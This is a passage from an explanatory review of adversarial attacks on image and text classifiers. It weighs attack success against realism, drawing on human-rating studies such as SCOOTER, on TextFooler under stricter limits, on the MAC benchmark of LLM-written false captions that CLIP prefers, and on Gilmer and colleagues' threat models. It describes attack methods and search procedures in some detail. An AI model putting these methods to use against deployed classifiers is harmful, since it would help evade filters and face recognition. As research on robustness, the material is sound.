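Fréchet distances from these papers can't be compared directly. Huang and Tang report 48.6 for DiffAttack and 70.9 for Natural Color Fool, so DiffAttack looks far more natural. Song and colleagues find the reverse in their test on Swin, with 52.7 for DiffAttack and 41.5 for Natural Color Fool. Chen and colleagues report 65.4 for DiffAttack and 67.6 for Natural Color Fool. Chen and colleagues' unaltered photographs score 57.8, which is worse than the 44.9 for Huang and Tang's adversarial images. The distance depends on the reference images and the number of images compared, and the attacks' settings may also differ.

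Success rates have similar problems. Huang and Tang count only answers that match a chosen wrong class, while Song and colleagues accept nearly any wrong answer. Accuracy under attack is also lowered by photographs that the classifier would get wrong without an attack. Only comparisons within one paper, on the same classifiers and images, are much use for judging which attack is stronger or more realistic.

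### Replacing words and rewriting sentences

Text attacks usually search a set of permitted versions *C*(*t*) of the original text *t*:

$$\max_{t' \in C(t)} L\big(f(t'),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{sim}(t,t') \ge \tau$$

A typical attack hides each word in turn to find the ones that most affect the model's answer. It then tries replacements for those words, discarding any that fail the similarity check, until the answer changes or it runs out of attempts. A 12-word caption with five synonyms per word has 60 versions with one word changed, but about 2.2 billion if the attacker may change any number of words.

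A synonym list limits the attacker's word choices but ignores context, so it may include "financial institution" as a substitute for the "bank" of a river. Morris and colleagues found that stricter lists and thresholds avoid more of these errors but leave fewer successful attacks.

Replacements proposed by a language model, by contrast, are fluent but can change the sentence's meaning. The model is given the whole sentence with one word hidden and proposes words that fit. For "the [hidden word] is asleep on the sofa", it may propose "dog", "cat" or "baby". All three are fluent, but a caption needs the one that matches the photograph, so this method relies on a separate check for meaning.

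Paraphrasing rewrites the whole sentence, so it can change the word order as well as the words. To check that the meaning is preserved, one can use a language-inference model to test whether each sentence follows from the other. Many paraphrases pass in only one direction. For example, "a dog chases a ball" implies "an animal chases a ball", but not the reverse. A classifier of film reviews might treat such a pair alike, but in image search the vaguer caption fits more photographs, so a different result may be correct.

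Some methods limit the distance between text embeddings instead of restricting the words. Fang and colleagues do this for prompts to image-text models and describe their attack as needing only queries. But the attack perturbs the model's text embeddings, and someone who can only type a prompt cannot set those directly. The altered embedding also may not match any words.

### False captions that CLIP prefers

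An attacker can leave the image unchanged and look for a fluent but false caption that CLIP scores higher than the true one. *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for such captions called Multimodal Adversarial Compositionality (MAC). The caption's meaning has to change, because scoring a paraphrase higher wouldn't be an error.

A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrites the original caption, and the new caption has to meet four conditions:

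- CLIP gives it a higher similarity to the photograph than the original caption.
- Several language-inference models agree that it doesn't follow from the original.
- The number of edits is less than half the average caption length in the dataset.
- It follows set rules, such as not simply adding "not".

The success rate is the share of photographs for which a caption meets all four. The table gives results for CLIP on COCO photographs.

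| Caption writer | Attempts | CLIP prefers the new caption | All conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no extra training | 1 | 28.52% | 6.88% |
| Llama, no extra training | 4 | 37.29% | 19.19% |
| Trained on its own successes | 4 | 43.08% | 34.64% |
| Trained on varied successes from 64 attempts | 4 | 47.93% | 42.10% |

With one attempt, about three quarters of the captions that fooled CLIP failed another condition, so counting only whether a caption fooled CLIP would have made the success rate four times as high. Training mainly taught the language model to meet the other conditions. The share of captions that fooled CLIP rose by about 11 percentage points, while the share that met every condition more than doubled.

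Early training also made the captions repetitive, with heavy use of words such as "man", "woman" and "vintage". Ahn and colleagues therefore selected training examples with a wider range of edits, which increased variety without reducing success. The captions transferred fairly well to other models. Those selected to fool CLIP met all the conditions 29.37% of the time on SigLIP and 19.84% on BLIP.

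The check for false captions compares only the two texts. "A man in a blue shirt rides a horse" doesn't follow from "a man rides a horse", but it may be true of the photograph, in which case CLIP should score the more detailed caption higher. Five people judged 50 video captions, and their judgements agreed well with the check even when they could see the video (an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). That sample is too small to rule out a moderate error rate, and it doesn't cover photographs. Since the language model trains on captions that pass the check, it may learn to exploit the check's mistakes.

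None of the four conditions requires a caption to be plausible. For a photograph of a baby sitting on a bed, Ahn and colleagues give the example "a bed is sitting on a baby". The sentence is grammatical, close to the original and clearly false, and CLIP scores it higher than the correct caption, but hardly anyone would write it under a photograph.

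## Attack strength against plausibility: what human ratings show

A rule that captions must also be plausible would have removed "a bed is sitting on a baby" from Ahn and colleagues' successes, and it couldn't have added any new ones. The same reasoning applies to every attack. If *A* is the set of inputs an attacker may submit and *R* is the set of realistic inputs, then

$$\max_{x' \in A \cap R} L(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in A} L(f(x'), y)$$

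because the search on the right covers every input that the search on the left does. An attacker who can find the best input for a model therefore never gains from a realism requirement, but the inequality doesn't tell us how much the attacker loses. Suppose a photograph has 1,000 permitted versions, 200 of them look natural, and looking natural has no bearing on whether a version fools the model. If 50 versions fool it, about ten of those also look natural, and the attacker needs only one. If just five versions fool it, there is a one-in-three chance that none of them looks natural.

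Real searches rarely find the best input, so a constrained attack sometimes beats an unconstrained one. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a model seems more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker, which they treat as a sign that the stronger attack got stuck. The inequality also applies only to the model under attack, and realism can help an attack transfer to other models or survive a defence. For example, Guo and colleagues' guided images survived purification more often than pixel noise did. The inequality doesn't cover pairs of attacks that can each make changes the other can't, such as when one recolours a photograph and the other redraws it.

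### Six image attacks and 346 raters

*SCOOTER* measured how much plausibility images lose under attack by collecting ratings from 346 people, each of whom saw the output of one attack. Three of the six attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, while cAdv and Natural Color Fool recolour parts of it. The other three (DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP) use diffusion models.

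Participants first took a colour-blindness test and had to pick out the modified picture in at least five of six practice pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They usually spent about six seconds on each image. Since they had just practised spotting alterations, they were probably more suspicious than someone scrolling through a website.

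A common mistake in such studies is to test for a difference, find none, and conclude that people can't tell the images apart. A small study could easily miss a real difference. *SCOOTER* instead used an equivalence test, in which an attack passes only if the ratings show that

$$-0.2 \le \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{altered}} \le 0.2$$

where the μ's are the average ratings of real and altered images. The margin of 0.2 roughly matches how much the average for real photographs varies from one group of raters to another. In simulated groups of 50 from the SemAdv study, it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11.

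All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failing doesn't by itself prove a difference, but the gaps were at least five times the equivalence margin.

| Attack | Method | Success rate | Rating, altered images | Rating, real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| SemAdv | Colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
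| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

The trade-off between attack success and realism is clear at the extremes. AdvPP made the most natural images but succeeded least often, and Natural Color Fool succeeded most often with the least natural images. The trade-off is weaker among the other attacks. ACA succeeded three times as often as SemAdv with nearly the same naturalness rating, and both ACA and DiffAttack succeeded more often than cAdv while producing more realistic images.

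*SCOOTER* concludes that success against models doesn't correlate with how natural the images look, but its own figures suggest that more successful attacks tend to get lower ratings. The rank correlation between success rate and average rating is −0.83. With six attacks, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Ranking the attacks by the gap instead gives a weaker correlation of 0.71 between success and gap size. Six attacks are too few to settle the matter. Each also ran at a single setting, so the study compares different methods and doesn't show what happens when one method has to make smaller changes.

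Real photographs were rated lowest in the AdvPP and ACA studies, where participants also took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. When the altered images were less obvious, people looked harder and began to doubt the real ones. Because an altered image's rating depends partly on what else the rater sees, the gap between the ratings of real and altered images is a better measure than the altered image's rating alone.

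Participants rated only images that had fooled the classifier, so AdvPP's score covers only the 8% of photographs on which it worked. They also judged whether an image had been modified, not what it showed. This matters most for ACA, because *SCOOTER* describes its images as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals. If some of these pictures no longer clearly show the original object, ACA's valid success rate is below 43%.

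### The hardened classifier

The target was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. An attack on it has to make changes that the training didn't cover, and these are likely to be easier to see. *SCOOTER* gives this as one possible reason why the colour attacks looked worse than in the papers that introduced them. Another is that those papers may have chosen flattering examples. The study can't separate the two explanations because it didn't collect ratings of images made against an ordinary classifier.

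Hardening the model against small pixel changes may also have affected the attacks unequally. Natural Color Fool makes large colour shifts unlike anything in that training, which may help explain why it had the highest success rate on the hardened model, at 92%. The same images were much less effective against an ordinary ResNet-50, which classified 66% of them correctly, compared with 53% of DiffAttack's images and 27% of ACA's.

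Within each attack, images that people rated as more natural did not transfer clearly better or worse. The rank correlation between an image's human rating and how many of four ordinary classifiers it fooled ranged from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv. Realism may still help transfer in other settings.

A seventh study tested GA-DMI-FSA, an attack designed for transfer. It creates images using a group of other models and stops at the smallest change that works on a separate group. Its images received an average rating of −0.52, the same as AdvPP's, but only 108 of 2,966 (3.6%) fooled the hardened classifier. The attack also failed the equivalence test.

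### Could a model or a formula replace the raters?

A human study of one attack costs about £215. *SCOOTER* also had GPT-4o, a commercial model that newer ones have since replaced, rate every image using much the same instructions and scale. This cost at most about $5 per attack.

| Images | Average rating, people | Average rating, GPT-4o | Share GPT-4o rated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.87 | 1.81 | 96% |
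| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29% |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |

GPT-4o ranked the attacks much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But it judged most AdvPP images to be real photographs, while people on average leaned towards "modified". A researcher could use such a model to reject clearly unnatural attacks without human raters, but a good score from it wouldn't show that an attack would fool people.

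The Fréchet distance did far worse. Computed from the features of the image model DINOv2, it ranged from 147 for Natural Color Fool to 1,865 for AdvPP, and it put the six attacks in exactly the opposite order to people. This looks damning for a measure that so many attack papers rely on, but part of the reversal may come from the number of images. For sets of *n*₁ and *n*₂ independent images, the expected value of the measure's first term, the squared distance between the average features, is

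$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat m_1-\hat m_2\|^2 = \|m_1-m_2\|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(C_1)}{n_1} + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(C_2)}{n_2}$$

so a small set gets a larger distance even if its images are perfectly natural. AdvPP produced 241 successful images and Natural Color Fool about 2,735, which makes the extra term for the altered images about 11 times as large for AdvPP if their features vary equally. A small set of successes may also cover fewer kinds of object than the full set of photographs.

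The kernel distance compares the same features, but its usual estimate doesn't grow as the image sets get smaller. SemAdv and AdvPP were the two most natural attacks by both this measure and the human ratings. But the kernel distance differed from the ratings in placing Natural Color Fool third, ahead of ACA and DiffAttack, so the number of images can't be the only problem.

Measures that compare each altered image with its original did little better. *SCOOTER* tested 15 of them, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. TOPIQ, a learned quality score, was the most consistent, but its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and below 0.15 for the other four attacks. Noise in the ratings may explain some of this weakness, since each Natural Color Fool image had fewer than two ratings on average. But AdvPP images had about ten each, and TOPIQ's correlation for them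 was only 0.10.

### Word replacement under stricter limits

For text, Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on a single attack to measure more directly how much strength it loses when its output must be plausible. They started with TextFooler, which replaces the words that most affect a classifier's answer with similar ones. People rated whether the changes preserved a passage's meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The researchers didn't ask how similar the two passages were, because people may call two passages similar even when one changed word has reversed the meaning.

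TextFooler's changes scored 3.28 on average, and those of an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, scored 2.70. Morris and colleagues considered 4 ("agree") the minimum for a valid attack. Guided by further human judgements, they raised the minimum similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 for swapped words and to 0.98 for whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. The table compares TextFooler before and after these changes, on classifiers built from the language model BERT. In the last two rows, the model's task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

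| Texts | Meaning score, original limits | Meaning score, stricter limits | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

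The altered sentences also became harder to spot. When people judged whether a sentence from a film review was real or computer-altered, their accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.8% (guessing would give 50%).

Attack success rates fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, far more than we would expect from any difference in realism among the image attacks. These figures probably overstate how much preserving meaning reduces success, because human reviewers would have accepted some of the harmless synonyms that a sentence encoder rejects, especially in short texts.

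A better search method recovered little of the success rate lost under the stricter limits. GeneticAttack's method tries many combinations of replacements and keeps improving the most promising. On the film-review sentences, it raised success only from 10.6% to 12.0%, while the average number of queries to the classifier rose from 27 to 4,432. Under the original limits, it raised success from 91.1% to 95.0%. Earlier papers had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack. Morris and colleagues attribute that advantage to TextFooler's looser limits, so its reported success came partly from less plausible examples.

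### What readers notice

Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the human tests to nine word-replacement attacks and 378 participants. Participants read film and service reviews of up to 50 words, labelled each one as positive or negative, and said whether they thought a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers judged it computer-altered |
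|---|---|---|
| None (original reviews) | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues say that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. Readers also disagreed with the original label on 11% of unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. Readers did only slightly better than guessing for CLARE and BAE, which both take their replacements from a language model.

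Attacks that did well on validity often did poorly on naturalness, and vice versa. BAE's texts were among the least suspicious but also among the least valid, because replacing a word with its antonym can change the label while the text still reads fluently. Kuleshov's attack nearly always kept the label, but readers found its texts suspicious almost two thirds of the time. If validity and suspicion were independent, about 29% of the altered texts would both keep their label and pass as human writing, compared with 70% of the originals.

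In texts they judged altered, participants found 45% of the replaced words, or 52% when told how many to look for. Picking words at random would find a share equal to the share of words replaced, which was at most 40%.

Replacing more words made texts more suspicious and less clear but had no measurable effect on validity. Limiting the number of changed words therefore helps keep texts natural more than it helps preserve their meaning.

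Readers were much more suspicious of unclear texts. They thought a computer had altered 87% of the texts they found least clear and 26% of those they found clearest. The role of grammar is uncertain. Dyrmishi and colleagues report no positive link between grammar errors and suspicion, because participants suspected 44.6% of texts in the "yes" group and 73.0% in the "no" group. But the questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar. If "yes" means that it did, readers were much more suspicious of ungrammatical texts, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

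### People as attackers

Algorithms may spoil the text only because they choose replacement words badly, and a person might be able to fool a classifier without doing so. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this with 43 paid participants in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. Each participant saw a film review online, with the words that mattered most to the classifier highlighted, and saw the classifier's new answer after every change. Participants could replace words but not add or remove any.

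Participants fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews when they could use any words, but on only 49% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. Language researchers who tried the constrained task did even worse. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the drop, because participants did the constrained task last, after they had practised. Fatigue may have contributed, since that task covered four reviews and took nearly two hours on average.

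Mozes and colleagues then ran four algorithms on the same reviews and asked other people to rate all the results for sentiment and naturalness on five-point scales. In the table, the loss of naturalness is the average drop from the original review's rating. Both this loss and the number of queries cover only successful attacks that kept the sentiment.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Loss of naturalness | Average queries |
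|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 11 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |

People kept the original sentiment less often than any algorithm did, although they were instructed to preserve it. Perhaps they focused so much on changing the classifier's answer that they overlooked how a reader would interpret the text. In one example, a participant changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the simplest", which raters still read as negative, but many other human edits must have changed the sentiment.

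Most differences in naturalness between human and algorithmic attacks were not statistically significant, but only a few dozen human attacks both succeeded and kept the sentiment, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The evidence that the human attackers were efficient is clearer. They used 11 queries per success, although this count leaves out the queries that produced the highlighting.

SememePSO, which replaces words with others that have the same basic units of meaning, seems to avoid the trade-off between success rate and plausibility. It fooled the classifier every time, kept the sentiment in 82% of cases and hardly reduced naturalness. But it needed about 141,000 queries per success, which a real service might notice or charge for. An attacker can apparently gain some plausibility by searching longer instead of accepting a lower success rate.

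The algorithms look much better in these results than in the earlier ones. In the tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues, SememePSO, listed as PSO, had 63.5% validity and the highest suspicion of all nine attacks. Differences between the texts used explain much of the gap. Mozes and colleagues used full film reviews, in which the attacks replaced about 4% to 8% of the words. Dyrmishi and colleagues used short texts and deliberately included heavily altered ones, with up to 40% of the words replaced. A long review gives the attacker more words to choose from, and one odd word affects its overall sentiment less.

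The results also depend on whether an attack must preserve a review's sentiment or its meaning, which is harder. Changing "dull acting" to "dull music" keeps the review negative but makes a different complaint, so Morris and colleagues would count it as a failure. TextFooler can therefore preserve the sentiment in 93% of its successful attacks even though most of them fail under stricter limits on meaning.

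### When an attacker needs plausibility

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that most research on defences required an attacker's changes to be undetectable, a constraint real attackers don't face. They considered what attackers can submit in practice and found no compelling case where a change would have to be undetectable even beside the original. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, but if a subtle change fails, they can use a more visible one or start from a different input.

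| Attacker | What the input has to do | Does it have to look natural? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone illegally streaming a boxing match | Show this match | No, the viewers want to see it |
| A spammer | Deliver an advertisement | Only enough for people to read it |
| A banned person passing cameras and guards | Show a real-looking, mostly uncovered face | Yes, the guards watch for anything odd |
| A thief unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition | Unlock the phone | No, nobody else is looking |

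Several popular examples are unconvincing under this analysis. Papers often imagine an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could cover the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A driver who subtly alters a number plate to confuse a traffic camera would gain little if a person reviewed the photograph. A spray that hides the plate from both cameras and people would work better.

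Gilmer and colleagues showed that a classifier protected against small changes can still fail against an attacker who only has to preserve the image's content. They tested Mądry and colleagues' classifier for handwritten digits, which withstands many attacks that change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. When they changed only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, its accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read the digits. Drawing a line across the image at random also fooled the classifier, after a median of six tries.

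The most plausible attack is to submit ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Its success rate per attempt is the model's ordinary error rate. If that rate is 5%, an attacker who can submit 20 unrelated photographs has a 64% chance of at least one error. An attacker who can choose the starting input can therefore succeed with completely realistic inputs. Many defences against small perturbations raise the ordinary error rate, which makes this attack easier.

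Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this. In his view, the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. For example, the fast gradient sign method finds errors at predictable points that ordinary inputs would almost never reach. Whether a defence is worth losing some accuracy on ordinary inputs then depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers using the tested method appeared at least 7.1% of the time.

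Goodfellow also defended research on small perturbations as basic science. A small enough change can't alter the correct label, so researchers can test a model on new inputs without paying anyone to label them. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks*, a forum post, adds that such attacks can be written as one short equation and require no knowledge of the subject matter. These are good reasons to study the attacks, but they don't show that the attacks are realistic threats.

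Researchers who work on text have had much the same argument. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that people and software can easily catch invalid words and grammar mistakes, so attacks that rely on them hardly threaten real systems. It accepts such examples only for training more robust models. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) reply that security research should start with what real attackers want. They collected datasets of security tasks and proposed a simple rule-based attack, which they say easily achieves attackers' goals and has more practical value.

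Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news and phishing messages have to get past an automatic filter and then convince a person, so a text that looks computer-altered is little use even if the filter misses it. But they agree that the right criteria depend on the attack, and they make an exception for systems that involve no people.

The two sides disagree less when validity and naturalness are treated as separate requirements. Spammers misspell words to evade filters, as Gilmer and colleagues note, and the resulting message is unnatural but still valid because it delivers the advertisement. A phishing message that claims to come from a bank must be both valid and natural, because a strange phrase may give it away. An attacker who only wants a program to fail may not need either property.

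The ratings therefore matter most when a person will see the input and has a reason to be suspicious. Natural Color Fool's garish colours wouldn't matter to someone trying to post a banned photograph, as long as viewers could recognise the picture. *SCOOTER* asked its raters whether the images looked modified, so its scores don't measure how recognisable they were.
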